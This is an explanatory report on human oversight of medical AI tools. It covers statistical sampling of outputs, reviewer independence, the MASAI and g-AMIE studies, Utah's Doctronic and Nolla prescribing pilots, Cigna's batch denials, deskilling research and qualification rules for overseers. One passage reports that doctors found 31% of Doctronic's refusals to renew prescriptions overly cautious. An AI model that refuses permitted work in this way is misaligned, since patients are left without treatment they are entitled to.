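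Some of these principles could backfire if a hospital applied them carelessly. Collective decisions protect against one biased or incompetent overseer, but they can also lead to loafing and the kind of waiting that Gaube and colleagues feared in hiring. A committee can reduce these risks if its members write down their opinions before they meet and one named person must act on the result. Asking radiologists to justify only their overrides would discourage them from overriding, so the hospital could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the radiologist agreed with the tool.

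Distrust also takes time and may offend conscientious staff. Laux answers that the alternative is misplaced trust. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, he said that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, so an ineffective overseer makes the public more confident in a system that is no safer. He would rather test overseers than rely on a checklist. An organisation can give someone two pages of instructions and record that it has trained her, but it won't know whether she can follow them until it tests her. He accepts that testing is slow and expensive.

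### Telling independent checks from duplicates

The hospital could also test whether a second overseer adds anything. It could take 100 archived scans on which the tool was wrong, mix them with ordinary scans, and give them to two reviewers separately. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 of the errors. If each one's misses are independent of the other's, they should catch about 84 between them. If they catch only 62, the second reviewer is finding almost all the same errors as the first. The hospital could then repeat the test with the second reviewer able to see the first one's answers, as in normal work, to measure how many more errors the pair misses that way.

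Having two people sign one report is likely to do badly on such a test, because the second person sees the first verdict and has good reason to accept it. Blind double reading should do better, particularly with an arbiter, but two radiologists with the same training and the same images will still miss many of the same errors. A radiologist and a safety officer have the best chance of catching different errors, because they look at different evidence.

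The hospital can easily destroy that advantage, for instance by using the radiologists' signed reports as the officer's reference labels. If his dashboard comes from the company that sells the tool, a fault in the company's logs can mislead both him and the tool's developers. If he reports only to the manager who chose the tool, he may find the right pattern, but the manager may not pass it on. For his check to be independent, he needs some labels from radiologists who haven't seen the tool's output, his own access to the raw data, and a second person he can report problems to.

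## How much case review can be dropped

Suppose an AI tool produces 10,000 outputs a month and a doctor needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 333 hours, while checking a random 5% takes about 17. A hospital that can spare only 100 hours could have doctors spend 36 seconds on every output, or spend the full two minutes on 3,000 and release the other 7,000 unchecked. A doctor with 36 seconds for a scan and the patient's history may catch very little, even though the first option looks safer because every output carries a doctor's signature.

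### What a random sample can certify

Suppose also that one output in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, so the tool makes about ten dangerous errors a month. If p is the rate of such errors and doctors check n outputs at random, the chance that their sample contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With a sample of 500, the doctors would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing dangerous in a given month, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that there was nothing dangerous to find.

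A clean sample does at least put an upper limit on the error rate. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for p gives that limit at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n. After a clean sample of 500, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 dangerous errors a month.

| Outputs checked | Doctors' time | Chance of finding none if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous | Highest plausible rate if they find none |
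|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 hours | 90% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 17 hours | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 5% | 0.1% |

The hospital can combine monthly samples, so six clean samples of 500 are as good as one of 3,000. This works only if the tool and the mix of patients stay the same. If the software is updated in the fourth month, the count has to start again.

The table also assumes that doctors recognise every dangerous error they look at. If they catch 60%, finding none in a sample of 500 only rules out error rates above about 1%. If they catch a third, as doctors did when editing AI drafts of patient messages, that limit rises to 1.8%.

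Sampling is much better at measuring common errors than rare ones. A tool that errs in 5% of cases should produce about 25 errors in a sample of 500, and a doubling to 50 would be obvious. Sampling can also suit a tool so accurate that, by the break-even rule, full review would add errors, because a second doctor can confirm each error suspected in an audit before anyone changes anything.

However, checking a sample shows only how good the outputs are on average, and it can't protect patients outside the sample. With a 5% sample, nobody checks the outputs for 95% of patients, including nine or ten of the ten patients who receive a dangerous output. Patients in the sample benefit only if the doctor checks the output before it takes effect, or soon enough to undo it.

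### Reviewing the AI's work afterwards

A hospital can also save doctors' time by changing when they review cases, without leaving any patient unchecked. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text about their symptoms and medical history but gives them no diagnosis or personal advice. A separate AI agent checks each reply and removes any such advice. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

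A primary care doctor later reads these alongside the full transcript. She can edit any part of the note and then either send the message or arrange to speak to the patient herself. The patient gets no individual advice until the doctor has decided. She still reviews every case but no longer has to conduct the interview.

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same ban on giving advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed everyone's work. g-AMIE outperformed both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the final decisions after review were also better. The doctors spent less time reviewing its work than doctors in earlier research had spent on full consultations.

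The comparison was probably unfair to the clinicians, who were not allowed to advise the patients they interviewed, as they normally would. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the doctors on many measures. Vedadi and colleagues think this may be because the doctors had less experience overall and were less familiar with this kind of interview. They acknowledge that the study does not match existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

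The better final decisions also don't show that the reviewing doctors caught the AI's errors. If the drafts were good, a doctor who approved them all unread would have done well too. One note from the study failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. A reviewer can easily overlook such an omission because nothing on the page is wrong. A hospital would want to plant similar omissions to see how many its doctors notice. It would also have to track how long cases wait, since a patient with a dangerous condition gets no advice until a doctor opens the file.

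### Fewer readers, or none

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

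The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the ordinary group, according to results published in 2025. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. They recalled 2.1% of women for more tests with AI and 1.9% without it. These results could not show which cancers had been missed, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. In early 2026 they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse.

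MASAI is strong evidence for dropping the second reader from most mammograms, at least with this software and similar radiologists. The radiologists also saw the software's marks, so the sorting alone may not explain the results, and a hospital that copied the sorting but hid the marks might do worse. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test dropping both readers.

Dropping the last human reader can save less time and carry more risk. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* cites a 12.5% cut in radiologists' workload when AI filters out straightforward non-cancer cases on prostate MRI, compared with 44% in MASAI. No radiologist reads the scans that the AI filters out.

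Some regulators already allow AI to report results without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In its main trial, the system detected about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those who didn't. In Europe, the company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence.

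The eye system still sends patients to a specialist when it finds disease. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have the eye disease. At the trial's rates, the system would refer 87 of them along with 81 healthy people. Specialists would examine 168 patients instead of 1,000 and could correct all 81 false alarms. The 13 people whose disease the system missed would wait for their next screening, typically a year later.

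Autonomous systems of this kind therefore remove review of the cleared photographs, where errors are hardest to see. A clinic could have specialists read a random sample of these photographs, but only about 13 in 832 would show missed disease, so they should expect to find one or two in a sample of 100. Repeat screening offers a second chance to catch slow diseases like retinopathy, but it would be useless for a brain bleed.

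### Utah's path from full review to sampling

In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic, an AI company, begin renewing prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change the treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

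The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how doctors' review shrinks as the Doctronic pilot grows. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health examines a patient's face and prescribes one of eight acne creams or other topical treatments.

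| Doctors' review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

If doctors found no dangerous errors among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. These rates are averages over a long list of drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192, so 250 patients with one renewal each would provide an average of fewer than 1.5 tests per drug. The original list includes both vitamin D and apixaban, a blood thinner. Doctronic could complete the first stage with almost no evidence about a dangerous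 drug that is rarely prescribed, because most of the evidence could come from common, harmless ones.

Reviewing afterwards gives partial protection. If a doctor spots a harmful interaction two days after the AI renews a 90-day supply, she can stop the patient taking most of it, but she is too late to prevent a severe reaction to the first pill. The agreement's list of benchmarks requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but gives no pass mark. The state has said the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on, which leaves officials to decide how many errors are too many.

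Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in advance seven months after launch. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

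Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would approve about 655 of these, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor. The 97% is a lenient measure because it counts a renewal if either doctor approved it. The second doctor also seems to have reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, so nobody else would have noticed a renewal that the first doctor wrongly approved. Having the second doctor review a random sample of approved renewals, without seeing the first doctor's verdict or the AI's, would help to find such mistakes. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

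The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors called 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Unless the AI also became better at telling safe renewals from unsafe ones, it would approve more of both. Doctors would then need to review the new version's decisions before anyone assumed that the old version's record still applied.

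The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and at most minor-to-moderate risk from disagreements between the AI and doctors. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, which a random sample of honest patients would probably never have exposed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

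The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one can remain on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. Officials refused. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. This was a good defence of the first stage, but the board's argument applies mainly to later stages, when most patients will receive their pills without a doctor's involvement.

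Doctronic has a better answer to the board in its proposal, which is part of the agreement. The company says clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, or by asking a standard set of questions. If so, the AI may ask more than a busy clinic does. The agreement rates can't settle this, because they don't compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renewed through an ordinary clinic. To make that comparison, the state would need to follow both groups and count events such as hospital admissions and missed doses.

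Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot. The state says medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that it adopted many of their suggestions, but the licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Officials have since set up a joint working group with the licensing board and removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the licensing board before its own pilot began, and a doctor chosen by that board will oversee the review of its prescriptions.

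Utah is extending the approach. In October 2026 it announced the Nolla pilot and two others, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor exercise plans (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). The companies behind those two need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. They could be especially useful when a company asks to move to a stage with less human oversight, since the company gains from a favourable count.

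### Reviews in name only

An organisation can officially require doctors to review every case while they check almost nothing. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program flagged tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches.

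Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that the process sped up payment for routine claims and denied nobody care, because it took place after treatment. But patients may still have to pay for treatment they have already had, and a doctor can't consider anyone's circumstances in about a second. Patients sued Cigna in California later in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. A law requiring a licensed reviewer would not have solved this problem by itself, because Cigna's reviewers were doctors.

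A technical monitor could have found the problem from the timestamps, without judging any claims. To catch doctors who take longer but don't pay attention, someone would have to mix in requests that the program has wrongly flagged and count how many the doctors approve. An insurer that saves money on every denial has little reason to run this test, so a regulator or outside auditor might have to do it.

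An honest 1% sample, with two minutes spent on each of 3,000 of the 300,000 denials, would take the same 100 hours and give a reasonable estimate of how often the program was wrong. It would also make clear that nobody had reviewed the other 297,000, so patients and regulators could object or ask for a review.

### Choosing which cases to review

Between full review and none, a hospital can select cases by risk, by the AI's uncertainty, at random or when a patient asks.

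| Cases that a doctor reviews | Errors that escape | What monitoring must supply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk cases | Dangerous errors in cases classed as low-risk | Samples of low-risk cases, and incident reports that test the classification |
| Cases where the AI is uncertain | Errors the AI makes confidently | Samples of confident outputs, and checks that confidence matches accuracy |
| A random sample | Most errors, and nearly all rare ones | Enough labels to measure the error rate, and separate counts for small groups |
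| Cases where the patient asks | Errors that patients don't recognise or challenge | Comparison of who asks, and samples from patients who don't |

Utah's acne pilot applies selection by risk to a whole task. The state accepted lighter review because the pilot's drugs are mostly mild. But risk also depends on the patient. Lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug on Doctronic's original list, is usually safe but can seriously harm a fetus. A hospital that classed all lisinopril renewals as low-risk would skip review for a patient who had recently become pregnant. Doctors have to write the exceptions, and a monitor can check whether the software applies them.

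Having doctors review only the cases where the AI is uncertain uses their time well if the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. A monitor can test this by checking whether outputs with 99% confidence are right 99 times in 100. But a tool that passes can still become overconfident after a change, such as a new scanner that makes small bleeds harder to see. The doctors would then miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

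Errors in high-confidence outputs are hard to find. Suppose doctors review the 1,000 lowest-confidence outputs from the tool with 10,000 outputs and ten dangerous errors a month, and seven of the ten errors are among them. The other three are somewhere in the remaining 9,000. If doctors also check a random 500 of those, they have about an 85% chance of finding none of the three. After six months, there is still more than a one-in-three chance that the random checks have found none. Reviewing these 1,500 outputs takes 50 hours a month, compared with 333 for all 10,000, and covers most of the dangerous errors, but the random sample is too small to give much warning about the rest.

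Review on request costs little and lets patients add facts the AI didn't ask about. But it works only if patients know that an AI made the decision and have some reason to doubt it. A patient whose usual pills suddenly look different may ask, but one whose scan the AI wrongly cleared has no sign of the mistake until she gets worse. Confident, well-informed patients are also likely to ask more often. If few requests come from people who speak little English, the monitor should suspect that they find it hard to ask before concluding that they are satisfied.

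Price proposes that experts audit random samples, which would show whether a tool's ordinary performance was slipping. To find rare, dangerous errors, a hospital also needs to check what happened to patients afterwards. A technical monitor could match every scan the AI cleared against later records and pick out patients who had emergency surgery for a brain bleed within a week. If there were six in a month, a radiologist could reread all six scans in 12 minutes, at the same two minutes each. This search covers all the unreviewed outputs, but it finds errors only after a patient has been harmed, and it misses patients who went to another hospital or died at home.

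## The skills each role needs and how they are kept

Matching cleared scans with later surgery requires someone who can link two databases, and it may also require someone who can recognise a small bleed in the matched scans. Few people can do both, so a hospital has to decide which skills each overseer must have and which a colleague can provide.

Gaube and colleagues list competencies for each layer of oversight in their CT example. The radiologist must be able to interpret head CTs, know what the tool is for and where it performs badly, recognise its failures, and weigh its output against the clinical context under time pressure. The people who monitor the tool over longer periods need the skills in risk assessment, audit and investigation described earlier. Gaube and colleagues don't list statistics, although they expect these monitors to tell random variation from drift, which is a statistical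 problem.

The table adds statistics and some detail. Its last column describes a role like that of the air traffic engineers who turn controllers' complaints into specifications for developers.

| Skill | Domain expert who reviews cases | Technical monitor | Person who links them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task knowledge | Can read a head CT without the tool and relate it to the patient's history | Knows which errors harm patients, but need not be able to read a scan | Can follow a radiologist's account of a miss and judge how serious it is |
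| The system's failure modes | Recognises them in a scan, for example after surgery or when the patient has moved | Knows which scanners, software versions and patient groups to chart separately | Turns repeated complaints into something the monitor can count |
| Statistics | Knows the tool's local error rate and what its probability score means | Sampling, control charts, missing data, uncertainty in small groups | Can explain to a committee how strong the evidence is |
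| Incident investigation | Records what she saw and what she thought before seeing the AI's answer | Reconstructs what the tool received, when the fault began and whom it affected | Checks that the clinical and technical accounts fit together |
| Awareness of own biases | Knows that the AI's answer, fatigue and fear of blame can sway her | Knows that averages can hide harm and that months of quiet charts breed neglect | Notices when they favour the profession they came from |
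| Authority | Can override the tool, get a second opinion and escalate | Can see raw data, obtain labels and take a pattern to those who can suspend the tool | Can call both experts together and get a decision by a deadline |

A course can teach everything in the table except authority, which the hospital has to grant. Awareness of one's own biases is probably the hardest to test. Gaube and colleagues expect radiologists to judge how far they can trust their own opinion under that day's workload. In their example of an automated insulin pump, the person overseeing it in real time also has to consider their own cognitive capacity. Low blood sugar can impair thinking, so a patient overseeing their own pump may be least able to judge its advice when it matters most.

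Knowledge of how an AI tool fails goes out of date. A radiologist may learn over a year that the tool marks calcifications as blood, and then a software update may fix that fault and introduce another. She needs someone to tell her what the update changed, because a general course on AI can't cover it.

### AI literacy and competency frameworks

Much of the literature on preparing people to work with AI uses the term AI literacy. Xie, Zimmerman and Eslami (2025), in *Exploring What People Need to Know to be AI Literate*, argue for tailoring AI literacy to people's roles and responsibilities. This fits the table, where the skills under each heading differ by role. A radiologist who can explain how a neural network learns may still not know that a 90% score from a badly calibrated tool is right only 70% of the time. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) argues that tests of AI literacy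 wrongly stress technical knowledge over practical skills such as interpreting outputs.

A 2022 framework from Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab comes close to the division between domain experts and technical monitors. It sorts healthcare workers into five groups according to what they do with AI. "Users" work with it in patient care, while "embedders" implement, evaluate and monitor it. The other groups set policy, lead adoption or create the tools. A hospital using this framework would give its radiologists and its safety officer different training, although some people would be both users and embedders.

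*Beyond Automation* starts from the purpose of medicine rather than from job descriptions. It proposes that clinicians who govern AI must be able to answer four questions: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the evidence means in the present circumstances. It also argues that technical competence alone becomes less sufficient as AI grows more capable. This argument supports keeping domain experts in oversight, particularly for cases like the 90-year-old who has already decided against surgery. But the proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that clinicians trained to answer these questions catch more wrong outputs.

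Judges have less guidance on the skills they need. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) describes definitions of AI literacy that centre on critically evaluating a technology's risks and benefits. The judiciary of England and Wales has issued guidance on AI since 2023, telling judges to understand the tools' limits, check their output, watch for bias and take responsibility for anything issued in their name. Most of this guidance concerns chatbots, but a judge reading a risk score needs to know other things, such as what share of defendants with that score later missed court and how the tool would treat a defendant with an incomplete record.

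### Whether training improves error detection

All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken AI training, so the trial couldn't show whether the training helped. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an older laboratory experiment that compared two kinds of preparation. The 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the software during training later checked more of the relevant readings before following its advice than the others did, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

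This suggests that letting the tool mislead radiologists in a practice session may work better than telling them it makes mistakes. The evidence is thin, because the experiment mainly measured how much people checked, its participants weren't doctors, and it couldn't show whether people would keep checking after months of working with a tool that is nearly always right.

When a hospital evaluates a course, it can also mistake greater suspicion for greater skill. Suppose a radiologist objects to 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones before the course, and to 75% and 12% afterwards. A test containing only planted errors would show a large improvement. But d′, which measures how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, would fall slightly, from 1.90 to 1.85. In 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, she would catch seven or eight more errors but object to about 66 more right outputs.

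A better test would mix right and wrong outputs, include a group that had not yet taken the course, and be repeated with new cases six months later. Without such a test, a certificate may do harm. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare*, which draws on workshops and fieldwork in hospitals, warns that requiring clinicians to do continuous digital literacy training adds to their burdens and creates a false sense of security.

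Doctors might instead learn from the tool by using it. If software keeps pointing out polyps that a trainee has missed, she may learn to see them herself. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

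Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found such a polyp in 31.9% of patients before the tool, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one afterwards were almost the same as before the tool (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), so the higher unadjusted rate may reflect a change in patients. By the third phase the median age had risen from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease had fallen from 26% to 15%. Older patients have more polyps, and in this study patients with that disease had fewer.

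Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small lasting benefit. Still, it does not support the hope that working with a tool will train its future overseers.

### How using AI can erode expertise

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, while depriving them of the practice they need to do it well. Researchers call the resulting loss of skill deskilling. Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma for AI, and add that people who rely on AI may lack feedback showing that their skills are fading.

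The loss of skill can go unnoticed for years. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm whose software had long handled the accounts for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they struggled to do the work themselves.

The best-known medical evidence comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four centres that introduced AI to detect polyps. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into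 cancer.

The 19 doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before exposure to AI (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of finding an adenoma after adjustment for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). All the doctors were experts who, according to The Hospitalist, had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

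The study can't establish that AI caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study was not randomised, that its periods were short, and that the season or the mix of patients could have played a part. Workload might also have contributed, because tired doctors find fewer polyps, and the doctors' total rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI.

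Budzyń's team was surprised that detection rates fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. This may mean that the best doctors had the most skill to lose. But some of the difference would appear even without deskilling, because a centre whose initial rate was high partly by luck would tend to have a lower rate in the next three months.

If AI did cause the decline in the Polish results, it probably changed how the doctors searched. A doctor who has come to expect a coloured box around each polyp might scan the screen less actively when no box will appear. The simplest explanation of deskilling, that doctors lose skills they don't practise, fits the results badly because nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period were still unassisted, which gave the doctors plenty of practice.

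In Norway, the six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using the tool and in 27.2% after the researchers removed it, which was not a significant drop. The rate fell for three of them and rose for the other three.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the Polish one from 0.53 to 0.89, so they overlap. At the bottom of the Norwegian range, the detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, not far from the Polish result. The studies also counted different growths and tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked with and without AI in the same months, whereas the Norwegians knew in the last phase that the tool was gone and may have returned to their old way of searching.

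Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who said that the Polish findings "temper the current enthusiasm" for rapid adoption. That seems fair. The findings are a good reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but not yet to assume that their performance will decline.

Oversight would suffer if reviewers became worse at catching the tool's misses. Neither study measured this directly, but finding a growth that the software has not marked takes much the same skill as finding one without software. Suppose the radiologist in the CT example used to correct 60% of a tool's errors and her skill falls by a fifth, roughly the relative decline in Poland. She would then correct about 48%. If the tool errs in 5% of cases, her review would do more good than harm only if she wrongly overrode less than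 2.5% of its correct outputs, down from 3.2% before the decline.

The loss of skill could also distort the technical monitor's measurements. If the radiologists who supply his reference labels no longer notice faint bleeds, the tool's measured error rate will fall, and he will report an improvement.

Having radiologists read some scans without seeing the tool's answers could protect both roles. The monitor at the larger hospital described earlier needed about 1,100 such readings a month. Split among 20 radiologists, that is 55 scans each, or four to five hours a month. They would practise reading without the tool while producing his labels, and he could compare each radiologist's results over time. The Polish results are a reason for caution about how much skill this would preserve, but the hospital would at least get early warning of a decline.

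### Watching a tool that rarely fails

Technical monitors are more likely to lose attention than expertise. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. They missed more of these double steps after the first half hour. Gaube and colleagues regard this weakness as a basic limit on oversight, because many oversight tasks involve long periods of passive monitoring.

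The danger is clearest when one person has to watch continuously and react within seconds. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. Some months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

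The safety officer looks at his charts every week or month, and software can alert him when an error rate crosses a limit. He doesn't have to stare at a screen, so Mackworth's results have little bearing on him. His problem is that he may have almost nothing to investigate. If his tools stayed stable, even a dozen control charts would give him a false alarm only about every two and a half years. When a real fault appears, he may have forgotten how to extract the logs, and the colleague who knew the database may have left.

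Too much work would do similar damage. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, takes a list of risks he first drew from reports on the Uber crash and applies it to healthcare. One is "learning lag", which occurs when an organisation's activities exceed its capacity to analyse them and learn from surprises. A safety officer responsible for 30 tools would probably close each alert as quickly as possible, with no time to ask whether three alerts had the same cause.

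Other industries maintain such skills by staging failures. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. US nuclear reactor operators must pass an operating test every year. A hospital could stage failures in a copy of its data. Once a quarter, a colleague could delete a field or lower the tool's scores for one scanner, then see how long the officer took to find the fault and whom he called. The exercise would also test the escalation route, including the clinical lead who is supposed to answer at night.

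### Four posts that already have qualification rules

The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but does not name a profession. Regulators in other fields have been more specific, but their requirements differ.

| Post | Professional licence | Engineering or science background | Access to the other kind of expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS clinical safety officer | Yes, current registration as a clinician | Not required, but must know risk management | Only in general terms: staff must be competent for their tasks |
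| EU qualified person for pharmacovigilance | Not required | Must know how to monitor the safety of medicines | Yes, a medically trained person must assist anyone who isn't one |
| EU medical physics expert | Not a medical licence, but a national authority must recognise the expert's competence | Yes, radiation physics | Works with the doctors responsible for the exposures |
| German technical supervisor of driverless vehicles | Driving licence for the type of vehicle | Yes, an engineering or technician's qualification | Not required, though the manufacturer must offer training |

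NHS standards require both the makers of health software and the organisations that deploy it to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. This would apply to the safety officer in the CT example if he held that post in an English hospital. He could still be a technical monitor in the sense used here, because a nurse or pharmacist can hold the post without being able to read a head CT. The rule ensures that he understands how patients come to harm, but he may still be unable to tell drift from chance.

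The qualified person for pharmacovigilance has the job most like aggregate monitoring. Companies that sell medicines in the EU must have one to run their systems for detecting side effects, many of which no doctor could recognise from a single patient. A 2012 EU regulation requires this person to have adequate knowledge of the work and enough authority to influence how the company does it. The person need not be a doctor, but if they have no basic medical training, the company must provide help from someone who has, and document that help.

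Medical physics experts are responsible for work such as measuring doses, testing equipment and analysing accidental exposures, while doctors decide which patients need radiation. An EU directive of 2013 requires hospitals to involve these experts closely in most radiotherapy, where a mistake can be fatal, but lets them consult the experts only as needed for many ordinary X-rays. A hospital could monitor AI in the same way, giving more of a specialist's time to a tool that clears scans on its own than to one that reorders a queue.

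In Germany, the supervisor of a driverless vehicle can switch it off and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. This is a hybrid role, which requires qualifications in both the task and the technology. Germany's 2022 ordinance requires a driving licence and a qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. That combination is easy to find because most engineers can drive. Adding statistical training to a radiologist's qualifications is also feasible, but training a statistician as a radiologist would take more than a decade.

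Of the four, the pharmacovigilance rule seems the best model for monitoring medical AI. The NHS rule would exclude a good statistician from the post even if a doctor worked beside her. A hospital that copied the pharmacovigilance rule could appoint her if it also gave her a named radiologist with time set aside to answer her questions. A weakness of all four rules is that they specify what the holder must know or have studied but set no minimum for how many faults the holder can find.

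### Whether one person can do both jobs

People who move from a profession into AI governance don't have to retrain from scratch. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) argues that social workers could learn what they need for such posts without a second master's degree. It calls this knowledge "production literacy", which includes the AI literacy of an ordinary practitioner and five further areas. Some of it is commercial, such as knowing why a vendor won't change its plans for one customer and which contract terms would let an agency that buys software switch vendors.

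That is encouraging for hospitals and courts, because the person who can ask a vendor the right question about a failure is often someone who knows what the failure did to a patient or client. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to medicine, hiring, air traffic control and insulin pumps, they found that detailed answers required people with expertise in the task, the technology, and governance and ethics. A hybrid expert may know enough about each to understand the answers without being able to supply them all.

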